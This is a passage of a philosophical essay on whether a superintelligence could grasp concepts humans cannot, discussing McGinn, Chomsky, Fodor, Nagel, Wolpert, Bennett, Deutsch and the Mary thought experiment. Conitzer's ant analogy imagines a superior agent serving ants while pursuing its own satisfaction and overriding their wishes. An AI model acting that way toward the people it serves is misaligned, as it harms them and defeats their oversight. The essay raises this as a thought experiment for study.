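Centuries of failure do not settle the matter either, and McGinn himself calls them suggestive but not conclusive. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that a lack of progress can never show that progress is impossible. She accepts that the present human brain will be unable to solve some problems, but adds that evolution or design might improve it. McGinn does not expect a general increase in intelligence to help. He writes that consciousness will baffle our descendants, however large their frontal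 lobes become, as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection.

### Why Chomsky and Fodor expect every mind to have limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Whether a question is a mystery depends on the kind of creature facing it. Rats, for example, cannot learn a maze that requires turning at prime-numbered junctions (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on), however long they train, but a person could work out the pattern.

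In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of human mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Without these constraints, the embryo would become a shapeless blob. Chomsky thinks minds are constrained in the same way, and that people should be grateful for their limits because a mind without built-in structure could not learn much.

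The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more abstract version. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, uses the name "epistemic boundedness" for the thesis that people's inborn make-up constrains which problems they can solve, and therefore what they can know. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Every mind has some built-in structure, such as a stock of basic concepts and ways of combining them.
2. Any such structure makes some hypotheses available and leaves others out.
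3. If a true hypothesis is among those left out, the mind can never come to believe it.

A missing concept is only one reason a truth might lie beyond a mind. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds limits of syntax, of abduction (inference to an explanation) and of implementation. A mind might have every concept it needs but be unable to combine them correctly. It might be able to state the right hypothesis but never think of it, or it might be unable to hold the hypothesis in memory.

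Fodor's reasoning shows only that a structured mind may miss some truths, since every hypothesis it leaves out might be false or might have an equivalent that the mind can state. Chomsky, arguing against David Deutsch, who thinks that human understanding has no such bounds, points out that infinite does not mean limitless, because English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. That is correct, but people can translate Greek into English. To show that humans have mysteries, Chomsky needs truths that no human sentence can express. His analogy with arms and wings makes such truths plausible but does not identify one.

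### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Davidson's objection

Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that the world doesn't depend on our minds, so there is no reason why everything in it should fit concepts we can form. If everyone's mind had always stayed at the level of a nine-year-old's, nobody could have understood general relativity, but it would have described the world just as well. Nagel thought we could be in a similar position, whether or not any cleverer beings exist to notice it.

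He repeated the idea in a later book, *Mind and Cosmos*. He wrote that the truth may be out of reach because of our "intrinsic cognitive limitations", and not just because humanity is at an early stage of its intellectual development (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012).

One of Nagel's targets was Donald Davidson, who in 1974 had questioned whether it makes sense to speak of concepts wholly different from ours. If visitors from another planet made complicated noises, we could treat the noises as a language only by working out what some of them meant. According to Davidson, we could do this only by assuming that the visitors agreed with us about most things. If we could translate none of the noises, we would have no evidence that the visitors were speaking at all. So nothing could show us that they had a scheme of concepts that we could not translate.

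Nagel replied that a philosopher among the permanent nine-year-olds could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that there is nothing to understand beyond what nine-year-olds can understand.

In Davidson's defence, the children and the adults share most of their concepts, so this is a partial failure, and his argument is strongest against total failure. He also objected to partial failure, arguing that we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion. But a child who can't follow general relativity has no rival opinion about it. A superintelligence that learned from human writing would presumably share many of our concepts and have others too, so Davidson's argument gives little reason to doubt that it could think of things we can't.

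### Wolpert's questions about mathematics and language

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute makes the most ambitious case for conceptual limits. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he works through twelve questions, each leading to the next.

Wolpert begins with evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should give a species only the mental abilities whose benefits outweigh the energy they use. If a complete science requires abilities that did not help our ancestors survive on the savanna, we probably lack them. But by the same reasoning, people should be unable to do quantum physics. Wolpert acknowledges this problem and suggests that language, writing and computers extended our original abilities, with each tool helping people to build the next. He suspects, however, that these tools only enlarged the abilities we already had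 and did not add new kinds.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of other species have existed, and all of them lacked some ability that a full understanding of reality requires. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next case will be like the previous $n$, when those were all alike, as

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule does not account for the fact that humans are exceptional in at least some ways. With $n$ in the billions, it implies that humans almost certainly lack some such ability too, but it also implies that humans almost certainly cannot do long division, because no other species can.

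Wolpert points out that every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite series of such statements. Human language has the same form. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool that people developed for everyday conversation could also express everything about reality. Mathematics may seem to describe nature so well only because we cannot conceive of the parts it fails to describe.

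Some mathematics supports this worry. A short phrase can pick out an infinite object, as "the decimal expansion of pi" does. But someone could in principle list all the finite strings of symbols, first those of one symbol, then those of two, and so on. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain every real number, so most real numbers have no description of their own in any one language.

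Science may not need those numbers. Instrument readings have only finitely many digits. If an ordinary computer could simulate any physical system, as the evidence about quantum mechanics suggests, then finite strings of symbols are enough to calculate the probability of every possible reading. Wolpert could answer that this evidence comes only from the part of reality we can conceive. But he could say the same of any evidence, so this answer would keep his worry from being refuted without giving any reason to think it is right.

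A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, cannot understand the answers to our questions about the universe, or even conceive of a question. Wolpert's central question is whether we are also unable to conceive of something equally basic to understanding reality, something we could not even list as unknown. He separates this from the limits that Gödel and Turing found, because people can describe those limits and prove that they exist.

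Wolpert notes that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, so if he is right, it may omit something that would refute it. He doesn't think this is a reason to reject the argument, any more than Gödel's theorems are a reason for mathematicians to distrust their proofs. He suggests that people might make progress by one day putting the question to extraterrestrials, their own redesigned descendants or AI systems. A yes-or-no answer would be easy to understand, though we might have no way to check it.

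### Whether understanding a question means that we can answer it

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals on which much of this depends. A monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it cannot understand the question either, and it is not puzzled. People do understand the questions that McGinn thinks they can never answer, so animals are not an example of a creature that understands a question but cannot understand the answer.

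McGinn's Humean mind is meant to be an example of a mind that can understand a problem but not its solution, since it wonders about boiling kettles but cannot conceive of molecules. He also mentions children, who often understand a problem before they can understand its solution. But the Humean mind is imaginary, and children's limits are usually temporary. These cases show that a mind can understand a problem without being able to understand its solution, which is all McGinn needs for his definition to make sense, but they don't make it likely that consciousness is such a problem for us.

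Dennett's objection also does not answer Wolpert's worry, because Wolpert is concerned with things we cannot even ask about. But this means Wolpert can never give an example. Anyone who believes in human mysteries must choose between questions that people understand, which they might answer after all, and questions nobody can state, for which direct evidence is hard to imagine.

### Picturing a thing and representing it

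Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand": having a theory that represents the world correctly and having a theory that makes intuitive sense. People can have either without the other. For centuries, astronomers found it easy to grasp the false theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. In quantum mechanics, physicists can write down equations for a particle that is in two places at once and use them to predict experiments, but many say they cannot make sense of what the equations describe.

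Vlerick and Boudry use "representational closure" to mean that a mind cannot, in principle, produce the true theory, and "psychological closure" to mean that it cannot, in principle, grasp that theory intuitively. They say that McGinn's talk of bafflement and spinning heads supports only psychological closure. A mathematician can handle infinity with equations while struggling to imagine infinite space, and a scientist might likewise write down the true theory of consciousness and find it as strange as ever.

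Chomsky finds another example in the history of physics. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and John Locke called it inconceivable. Later physicists settled for theories they could understand, even if the world those theories described didn't make sense to them in the way Newton had wanted. Chomsky thinks this seriously lowered the aims of science. But the theories worked, and engineers have used Newton's to send spacecraft to other planets.

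The criticism of McGinn is good but incomplete. If his argument about how scientists form new concepts succeeded, it would show that they could not produce the true theory at all, however strange a theory they were willing to accept. But Vlerick and Boudry are right that he would have to rule out all possible future science to prove this, and that he hardly discusses actual brain research. They quote a 1991 review in which Dennett made the same complaint and said McGinn should at least "take a peek" at the concepts that new technology had made available. They accept that there may be things people cannot understand, and claim only that McGinn has not shown it.

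For a superintelligence, representational closure matters much more, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance. A mind that can state a theory and calculate with it can use it to build things, even if the theory never feels natural.

### A theorem about vocabularies

Bennett (2023) gives the idea a mathematical form in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. He starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same programming language as AIXI. Bennett concludes that nobody can say how intelligent a piece of software is without including the physical system that connects it to the world.

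His definitions build on one another:

- A state is one way the environment could be, and a fact is a set of states, namely those in which it is true. $P$ is the set of all such facts.
- A vocabulary $\mathfrak{v}$ is a selection of facts from $P$, normally a finite one. Bennett compares it to a window onto part of the environment.
- A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Its completions are the statement itself and every statement that adds further facts to it. $E_x$ is the set of completions of $x$.
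- A task consists of a set of inputs $I$ and a set of correct outputs $O$. Inputs and outputs are both statements, and every output completes an input.
- A policy $\pi$ is a statement that restricts which outputs the system may choose. It is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs, so that $E_I \cap E_\pi = O$.
- The weakness of a policy is its number of completions, $|E_\pi|$. A weak policy rules out little.

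Suppose a robot controls a garden tap and has a vocabulary of four facts: the soil is dry, the soil is wet, the tap is open, and the tap is closed. On dry days, the correct output is dry soil and an open tap. Two policies fit those days. "The tap is open" has three completions, because it can stand alone or be combined with dry or wet soil, while "the soil is dry and the tap is open" has only one. The weaker policy covers more situations, so it is usually more likely to be correct in new cases. Here, however, it floods the garden on the first wet day. No policy in this vocabulary is correct for both dry and wet soil.

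We can now add a fifth fact, "the tap suits the soil", which is true when the soil is dry and the tap is open, or when the soil is wet and the tap is closed. An output counts as correct if it includes this fact. On dry days two policies fit again: "the tap suits the soil", with seven completions, and "the soil is dry and the tap suits it", with two. The weaker policy now works on wet days as well. The new fact gives the robot a better policy to choose without making it better at choosing between policies.

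Bennett measures this advantage as utility, the largest value of $|E_\pi| - |O|$ among the correct policies. For the dry-day task, utility is 3 − 1 = 2 with the small vocabulary and 7 − 2 = 5 with the larger one. According to his proposition, the most intelligent choice for any task is the vocabulary with the greatest utility, together with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. By "most intelligent" he means most likely to carry over from a few examples to new cases. Utility is greatest when the vocabulary is the whole of $P$. No buildable machine would reach this bound, because physical systems have finite vocabularies, and a very large vocabulary could make tasks too hard to compute.

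The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett argues that any other assumption would mean the environment favored some goals over others, but the tasks people care about are surely not a random sample. The robot's statements also join facts only with "and". A mind that could use "or" could define the fifth fact from the other four, which in Bennett's terms would give it a richer vocabulary.

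The proposition proves, under its assumptions, that the best attainable behaviour depends on vocabulary as well as learning. It doesn't show how poor the human vocabulary is, or how rich a machine's could be. Bennett expects artificial general intelligence to be "safer, but more limited" than others have predicted, though his bound for an ideal vocabulary could be far above anything people can do.

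### Conitzer's ants

If minds differ in their concepts, a superintelligence might understand things that people never could. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks it would probably have options that no human could have dreamed of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and write memoirs about it.

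In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms, release them beside the ant colonies and spear them, usually before the anteaters have eaten many ants. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they have no concept of a farm. In another, a fungus is killing the ants. The humans are only allowed to give the ants information and cannot explain infectious disease to them, so the colonies die. In a third, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them into space at close to the speed of light.

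The stories illustrate a large conceptual gap but are not evidence that there will be one. Unlike ants, people have languages in which a machine could try to explain its plans. Conitzer considers the possibility that superintelligence will not go much further than people can follow, perhaps because language, culture and help from AI allow us to keep learning. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human brains are already close to the best possible, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He notes that after a century people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics, though Vlerick and Boudry would point out that people use it anyway.

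The superintelligence could also have conceptual limits. Fodor's reasoning applies to it as well as to us, because it too would have some structure. If it learned mainly from human writing, it might inherit gaps in human thought, the "abstraction barrier" that Genewein and colleagues describe. It might also have gaps where people have none. Conitzer imagines an AI that far surpasses us intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human, which could make it hard for the AI to act as we would wish. Similarly, Chomsky mentions that ants and bees navigate in ways that people can match only with instruments, though people surpass them at almost everything else.

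### Why this is a relative limit

McGinn applies the distinction between absolute and relative limits to cognitive closure. Armadillos cannot do arithmetic and people can, so arithmetic is only relatively closed. He thinks most problems are like this, but he leaves the question open for consciousness. A mind that thought about brains and feelings as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might solve the problem easily, but he would not be surprised if no mind could.

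A truth that one mind cannot conceive is still true, and another mind may be able to grasp it. This differs from a logically impossible task, such as writing 97 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, which no mind can do because no such numbers exist.

It is easy to slide from the claim that every mind has limits to the claim that some limit holds for every mind. If $C(m,t)$ means that mind $m$ can conceive truth $t$, the two claims are

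$$\forall m\, \exists t\; \neg C(m,t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists t\, \forall m\; \neg C(m,t).$$

Even if every mind misses some truth, there may be no truth that all minds miss, because each mind could miss a different one. For example, no one speaks every living language, but every living language has speakers. Fodor's and Chomsky's reasoning supports at most the claim that every mind misses some truth.

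Even if no mind could grasp a certain truth, machines that could grasp many other truths that we cannot would still be well above the human level. Such limits would keep machines near our level only if they shared nearly all of our gaps. Nothing in the general nature of minds makes this likely, but machines that learn their concepts from us might share more of those gaps than machines that don't.

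## The view that humans can already understand anything explicable

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans can come to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a machine might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

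### Deutsch's argument

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post that quotes the book at length, includes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that this could mean two things. If our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lack something that no automation could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch calls that an appeal to the supernatural, no better than believing in the goddess Persephone.

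Deutsch thinks people can explain anything because they form ideas by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Talking to the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he contrasts this with evolution, which can change an animal only in small steps, each of which must leave it able to survive. An engineer can imagine an aircraft with paper wings and reject the idea without building one. Deutsch says being universal means "we can get to any idea" and judge whether it is a good one.

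He also thinks that this ability arrived in a single jump. Systems for writing numbers illustrate such a jump. If every number needed its own symbol, people would soon run out of symbols, but the ten digits can express any whole number, and no other system could express more of them. However, the digits are universal only for whole numbers. They need an extra sign to express −3, and no finite string of them gives pi exactly. So a system that can express everything in one domain may still be limited in a wider one.

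Deutsch guesses that every true artificial intelligence would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer like us. He tentatively assumes that there are no levels between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, but grants that there might be.

### Two kinds of universality

Computational universality is the ability to carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. People have it if they can use pencil and paper, because every algorithm breaks down into steps simple enough for anyone to follow. Explanatory universality is the ability to come to understand anything that can be explained. It is tempting to derive the second from the first:

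1. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any algorithm.
2. Some algorithm reproduces everything a superintelligence does when it thinks.
3. So a person could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking.
4. Anyone who carries out the steps by which a mind understands something can come to understand it too.
5. So a person could understand whatever a superintelligence understands.

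Bostrom accepts the first step, writing in a note to *Superintelligence* that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to act as a Turing machine, and that a gifted and docile chimpanzee might conceivably manage it. The second step is plausible if ordinary computers can simulate any physical system, as quantum theory seems to imply.

The fourth step is the weak one, as Bostrom's *Genius dogs* (1997) shows. This joke proposal, posted to a mailing list, was to train twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine by pressing with a paw in response to coloured lights. Someone would then copy their brains into a very fast computer, where the dogs would run along a virtual tape and carry out its instructions. If one dog made a mistake, the others would outvote it. With the right program, the system as a whole would perform feats of genius that none of the poodles understood.

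A person following a superintelligence's program by hand could be in the same position as the poodles, performing every operation without knowing what it is for. In the discussion of Deutsch's book, one commenter says he could have learned symbol manipulation in kindergarten, but nobody could have explained to him then what group theory implies for semiconductors.

People can also understand things they cannot compute. Another commenter mentions the Ackermann function, whose values grow so fast that nobody could write most of them out. A student can learn its definition in a few minutes and prove things about it. Deutsch similarly argues that if the laws of nature contained a function that no algorithm could evaluate, physicists could still write it as $f(x)$ and study its properties, though they could not make some predictions.

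So computing something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it, and explanatory universality needs an argument of its own.

### Adding parts to a brain

Deutsch does not rely on the fourth step. In *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why machines would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and Deutsch addressed hardware and software separately.

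On hardware, he considers the possibility that some thoughts require a special part of the brain. Suppose a woman is born without the part that gives other people mathematical insight. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that worked out the right signals and sent them to the same places would do the same job, so it would give her the insight.

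This argument is better than the one from pencil and paper, because the device would become part of her thinking. But it shows only what a person could understand after an upgrade, and the same reasoning applies to animals. Deutsch told Patel that rearranging an ape's neurons in detail could probably give it a fully human intellect, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to create a person in such deficient hardware.

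If an ape's brain could run a human mind, the important difference between apes and people is their software. In that case a human brain, perhaps with extra hardware, might be able to run a program as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ape's. For his view to hold, Deutsch has to show that no such program could exist.

People in online debates about AI sometimes defend his conclusion by analogy with computers. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can do less than a Turing machine, but no known kind of computer can solve problems that a Turing machine cannot. Similarly, they say, humans crossed a threshold that honeybees did not, and there is no higher one, so an ordinary person would be closer to the best mind anyone could build than to a bee.

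Critics reply that an ant's brain may be a universal computer too. Defenders answer that nobody can teach an ant to follow arbitrary algorithms, whereas people can learn to and even invented the idea. That answers the point about ants well, but it relies on a threshold in learning rather than computing. Turing defined computation precisely, but nobody has defined learning or explaining in a way that would support a similar theorem. Deutsch himself told Naval that nobody can prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of it.

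### Whether a hidden part of the world would be supernatural

Deutsch's case therefore rests on his other claim, that anything beyond human understanding would be inexplicable. This looks circular, because the claim holds only if people can understand everything explicable, which is what Deutsch is trying to show. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural.

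The comparison with Persephone does not help much either. The Greeks explained winter by her yearly stay in the underworld, which was a bad explanation because many other stories would have done just as well. Rees only said that there might be a hidden part of reality, and did not use it to explain anything.

Alan Forrester argues in *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom* that if a superintelligence could understand things that rational and scientific methods could not reach, those things would interact, directly or indirectly, with everything we do understand. We could not understand the interactions, so we would not properly understand anything. Forrester adds that Bostrom undermines himself, because he uses science and critical discussion to argue for a kind of mind that would make them unreliable.

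The premise about interaction may be true, but people can understand one part of the world well without understanding everything that affects it. Astronomers predicted eclipses long before anyone had a theory of gravity. Chemists worked out the formula of water before they knew that atoms had nuclei. Both groups had real knowledge, even though it was incomplete and later discoveries corrected some of it.

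Bostrom's supposed contradiction also disappears if the superintelligence uses the same methods as we do. It might guess and criticise as scientists do, but be able to form guesses that no human could. Critical discussion would still reliably find errors in the ideas people had, but people would never discuss some ideas because they couldn't form them.

Patel asked Deutsch what could show that he was wrong. Deutsch said no experiment could, because his view is a philosophical theory. But he said every claim of a permanent limit he knows of is a bad explanation. Someone who says a problem is insoluble without explaining why could say the same of any problem. He compared such claims to the theory that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was now reciting a script.

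It is reasonable to ask why human understanding would have a limit. Fodor and Chomsky's explanation is that every mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can grasp. Deutsch could still call this incomplete because it does not identify a particular truth that people cannot grasp. But the lack of a good argument for a limit would not show that there is no limit.

Good evidence of a limit would also be hard to find, as it is for Wolpert's unaskable questions. A commenter on Deutsch's book points out that people could not think of an idea beyond their limit and could at most notice that they were confused. Like Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds, they might wrongly conclude that there was nothing more to understand. People's inability to name such an idea is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, though it isn't evidence that one does either.

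### Whether a finite mind can be universal

A Turing machine has unlimited memory and a brain doesn't, so some critics conclude that no person is really universal. Deutsch agrees that brains have limited memory but rejects the conclusion. When he says that people can run any program, he means that only speed and memory limit them, and that people can add both. They need to be able to add memory when they need it, not to have infinite memory from the start.

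This works for storage, since anyone can buy another notebook. But understanding an explanation requires thinking about several parts of it together, and Bostrom writes that human working memory holds only about four or five items at a time. He also cites a finding that the difficulty of learning a category defined by a logical rule rises in proportion to the length of the shortest rule that defines it, and that people usually find even rules with three or four terms very hard to learn.

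Suppose a child has to sort cards by an unstated rule, under which a card belongs if it is large and striped or small and plain. The child has to keep track of size and pattern together, because neither alone determines whether a card belongs. If the rule involved twenty features instead of two, an adult could write it down and apply it correctly to every card, but might never see what the cards that belong have in common.

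People often work around the limits of their working memory by inventing a new concept. Someone who has learned the word "prime" no longer has to think about a list of failed divisions. Deutsch could argue that people can always do this, so a small working memory only slows them down. People can do it in many subjects, but nobody has shown that every complicated truth can be broken into pieces small enough for a human to grasp. Bostrom suggests that minds with larger working memories might intuitively see some relationships that people can only calculate laboriously.

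Deutsch's best reply is that people could enlarge their working memories too. The commenter who imagined his kindergarten self agrees that he might come to understand anything with enough gradual additions to his brain. But he adds that this future self might not be able to explain what it understood to him as he is now.

### Where universality begins among people

Patel raised a different objection with Deutsch. More than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, which he said meant they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He argued that if these people are universal explainers, they should be able to learn quantum computing, or even invent it.

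Deutsch replied that they could learn it. Some people have brain damage that would prevent them, but he thinks a problem affecting a fifth of the population must be one of software. His example is Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has nothing about his brain preventing it, but has never wanted it enough to do the work. Deutsch also mentioned relatives of his who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

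Patel objected that identical twins adopted by different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which he said is roughly what one would get by testing the same person on two different days. Deutsch answered that something about the twins, such as an aspect of their appearance, might lead adults to treat them alike without realising it. He also said that genes can affect a mind's software, and that inherited software can still change.

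Deutsch's hidden cause is possible, but he gives no evidence for it. The evidence from twins doesn't refute him, because a trait can be strongly inherited in present conditions and still respond to conditions nobody has tried. The problem is that almost nothing could refute him. If a man studies quantum computing for ten years and still doesn't understand it, Deutsch can say that the man had the wrong software or didn't want to understand it enough.

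The reply also makes Deutsch's conclusion about machines less reassuring. On his view, a person who never learns to read a deposit slip is the same in kind as the person who invented the theory of quantum computing. So two minds can be the same in kind even though one regularly does things the other will never do. A superintelligence could be the same in kind as Deutsch and still be much further ahead of him than he is of the people in Patel's survey.

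### When a difference in degree is large enough

A difference in speed can have the same practical effect as a difference in kind, as it might if a machine thought ten million times faster than a mathematician. That ratio comes from Bostrom's comparison of hardware. He notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles. The comparison doesn't measure how fast machines think, because a processor cycle and the firing of a neuron do different amounts of work.

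Now suppose that the machine finds a proof in one minute, and that each step of the proof depends on the one before. The mathematician, working 2,000 hours a year, would need

$$\frac{10^7 \text{ minutes}}{60 \times 2{,}000 \text{ minutes per year}} \approx 83 \text{ years}$$

to do the same thinking. If she started at 25, she would finish at 108. She could understand any single step, and with unlimited time she could understand the whole proof. In practice she would die before she reached the end, while the machine could find 1,440 such proofs in a day.

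More mathematicians would not help much, because each would have to wait for the previous one's result. For a long chain of reasoning, a billion people may be no faster than one. This is a problem for an argument quoted in the comments on Forrester's notes, which holds that a machine that thought a billion times faster than a person would be worth about a billion people, and so would add only a seventh to the thinking power of a world of seven billion. That estimate may be fair for work that people can share out.

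Deutsch could reply that people don't have to repeat all of the machine's thinking. They can learn the main idea of a proof and leave the checking to a computer, as mathematicians did in 1976 with the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. People can often catch up this way, because explaining an idea usually takes much less time than finding it. But then the machine makes the discoveries, and people learn about some of them later.

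Deutsch accepts that there are large differences in degree between people. In *Creative Blocks*, an essay on why nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence, he writes that an exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Scott Aaronson uses a similar difference to define superintelligence, describing a mind whose understanding exceeds that of the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. This definition does not require any thoughts that von Neumann could never have understood. Pinker, a psychologist, objects that people can imagine superpowers too, and that imagining something doesn't make it physically possible. Aaronson answers, much as Sotala does, that the constraints on the brain's evolution leave little reason to think it is near the physical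 maximum.

A superintelligence can also surpass us by having many more people, without minds that differ in kind from ours. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. He counts MegaEarth's civilisation as a collective superintelligence, although everyone in it is human.

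### How much speed and scale would matter

Some of Deutsch's allies doubt that speed is so important. Forrester points out that people thought at today's speed for thousands of years without making much progress. Good methods and institutions clearly matter, and a fast mind with bad methods might only repeat its mistakes sooner. But a machine that learned from human science would start with the methods people have now, which have produced a lot in four centuries. Although it would still have to wait for experiments, a mind running a million times faster than ours could, by Bostrom's calculation, do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

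Bostrom also argues that a fast mind could eventually develop the technology to build a better one. In *Danger Ahead With AI*, Wilks (2019) finds this odd because faster processors have not improved the quality of AI by themselves. He credits the improvement to better theories and algorithms, along with greater capacity. He is right that speed does not automatically improve quality. But Bostrom claims that a fast mind could do the research, and research produces better theories and algorithms.

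Copying minds is another way to gain scale, but Deutsch expects less from it than many people do. Each copy needs a computer to run on, so two copies that share one machine each get half of its memory and processing time, and someone has to pay for any extra hardware. He told Naval that copying minds would probably still increase the world's creativity a great deal, though he does not expect an explosion.

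Deutsch expects people to keep up with machines mainly because they could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Bostrom argues that this is likely to be difficult. Making sense of information is mostly what slows people down, and a faster connection to a computer would not help with that. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so a device that passed thoughts directly into a brain would have to translate them, which might be as hard as building a human-level AI. If so, machines could be far ahead of people for a long time before anyone could speed up a brain to match them.

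Deutsch's view does not limit how well machines that cannot explain things can perform, either. He told The Spectator Australia that artificial general intelligence is nowhere near and that existing language models are not the way to achieve it. Even if he is right, language models have already helped to overturn experts' decades-old beliefs about algorithms. A machine could therefore surpass people in one field after another without being what Deutsch calls a person. People might be able to understand all of its results but have time to study only a few.

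## The view that a mind without experience cannot be fully intelligent

Deutsch's claim is about explanations, but people also know things they seemingly can't learn from any explanation. A botanist can explain everything about mangoes to someone who has never eaten one, and that person still won't know what a mango tastes like. A machine with no experiences would lack all such phenomenal knowledge. Some writers conclude that it could not be fully intelligent, however good it was at mathematics or engineering.

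By Bostrom's definition, the missing knowledge matters only if it makes the machine worse at some tasks. Most arguments in this tradition do not establish whether it does.

### Hume's copy principle and his exception to it

In *Of Ideas, their Origin, Composition, Connexion, Abstraction, &c*, the opening part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are vivid and include sensations, passions and emotions, such as the sight of a sunset or a burst of anger. Ideas are the fainter images people use in thinking, such as the memory of that sunset. In his later *Enquiry* (reproduced on the website Luminarium), he wrote that "all our ideas or more feeble perceptions are copies of our impressions". Philosophers call this the copy principle.

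The copy principle allows for imagination, because people can rearrange what they have copied. Anyone who has seen a horse and felt virtue can imagine a virtuous horse, though nobody has met one. Hume also pointed out that people who lack an impression seem to lack the matching idea. Higher Philosophy's *The origin of ideas*, a modernised version of the *Enquiry*, includes his examples of a gentle person who cannot form an idea of determined revenge and a selfish one who cannot easily conceive of great friendship.

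Hume then described an exception to his principle. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone shows him all the others in order from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man could probably imagine the missing shade. In the abridged *Enquiry* from Higher Philosophy, he dismissed the case as too unusual to justify changing a general rule.

The exception is more important than Hume allowed, because many unfamiliar things lie between familiar ones. But it has limits. Screens mix red, green and blue light, so we can describe a colour on a screen by three numbers between 0 and 1. If the man knows the shades on either side of the missing one, he can find it by averaging them:

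$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0, 0, 0.6) + (0, 0, 0.8)\big] = (0, 0, 0.7)$$

Someone who has seen only greys can't reach red in this way. The three numbers for a grey are always equal, as in (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so the average of any two greys is another grey and never red, which is (1, 0, 0).

She can still write down (1, 0, 0), work out how a camera will record it and program a screen to display it. Hume would say she has no idea of red, because he thought of ideas as images. If reasoning can also use numbers and words that call up no image, the copy principle limits her imagination but not her reasoning.

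### Nagel's bat and Jackson's Mary

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gave the best-known modern example of an experience that people cannot imagine. Most bats find their way by sonar, using the echoes of their high-pitched cries to judge the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of objects. Nagel assumed there is something it is like for a bat to do this, which is what he meant by saying bats are conscious. He could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But this told him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

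Nagel concluded that some facts are beyond human understanding, a conclusion he repeated in *The View from Nowhere*. But he thought outsiders could still study a creature scientifically. A Martian who could not see could understand lightning as a physical event, and Martians or intelligent bats might learn more about the human brain than people ever will. He also doubted that consciousness has any implications for an organism's behavior. His argument is therefore about what a mind can know, and gives little reason to think that a mind without experience would perform badly.

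In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument, known as the knowledge argument, is:

1. Mary knew all the physical facts about colour vision before she left the room.
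2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a new fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So there is at least one fact about colour vision that is not physical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* article calls the knowledge argument one of the most discussed arguments against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. But intelligence could be limited even if physicalism is true, provided Mary lacked some knowledge that she could not get by study. Many physicalists accept that she did, and say that she learns an old fact in a new way. Similarly, a reader who knows that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* learns something on hearing that Samuel Clemens wrote it, although Twain and Clemens were the same man.

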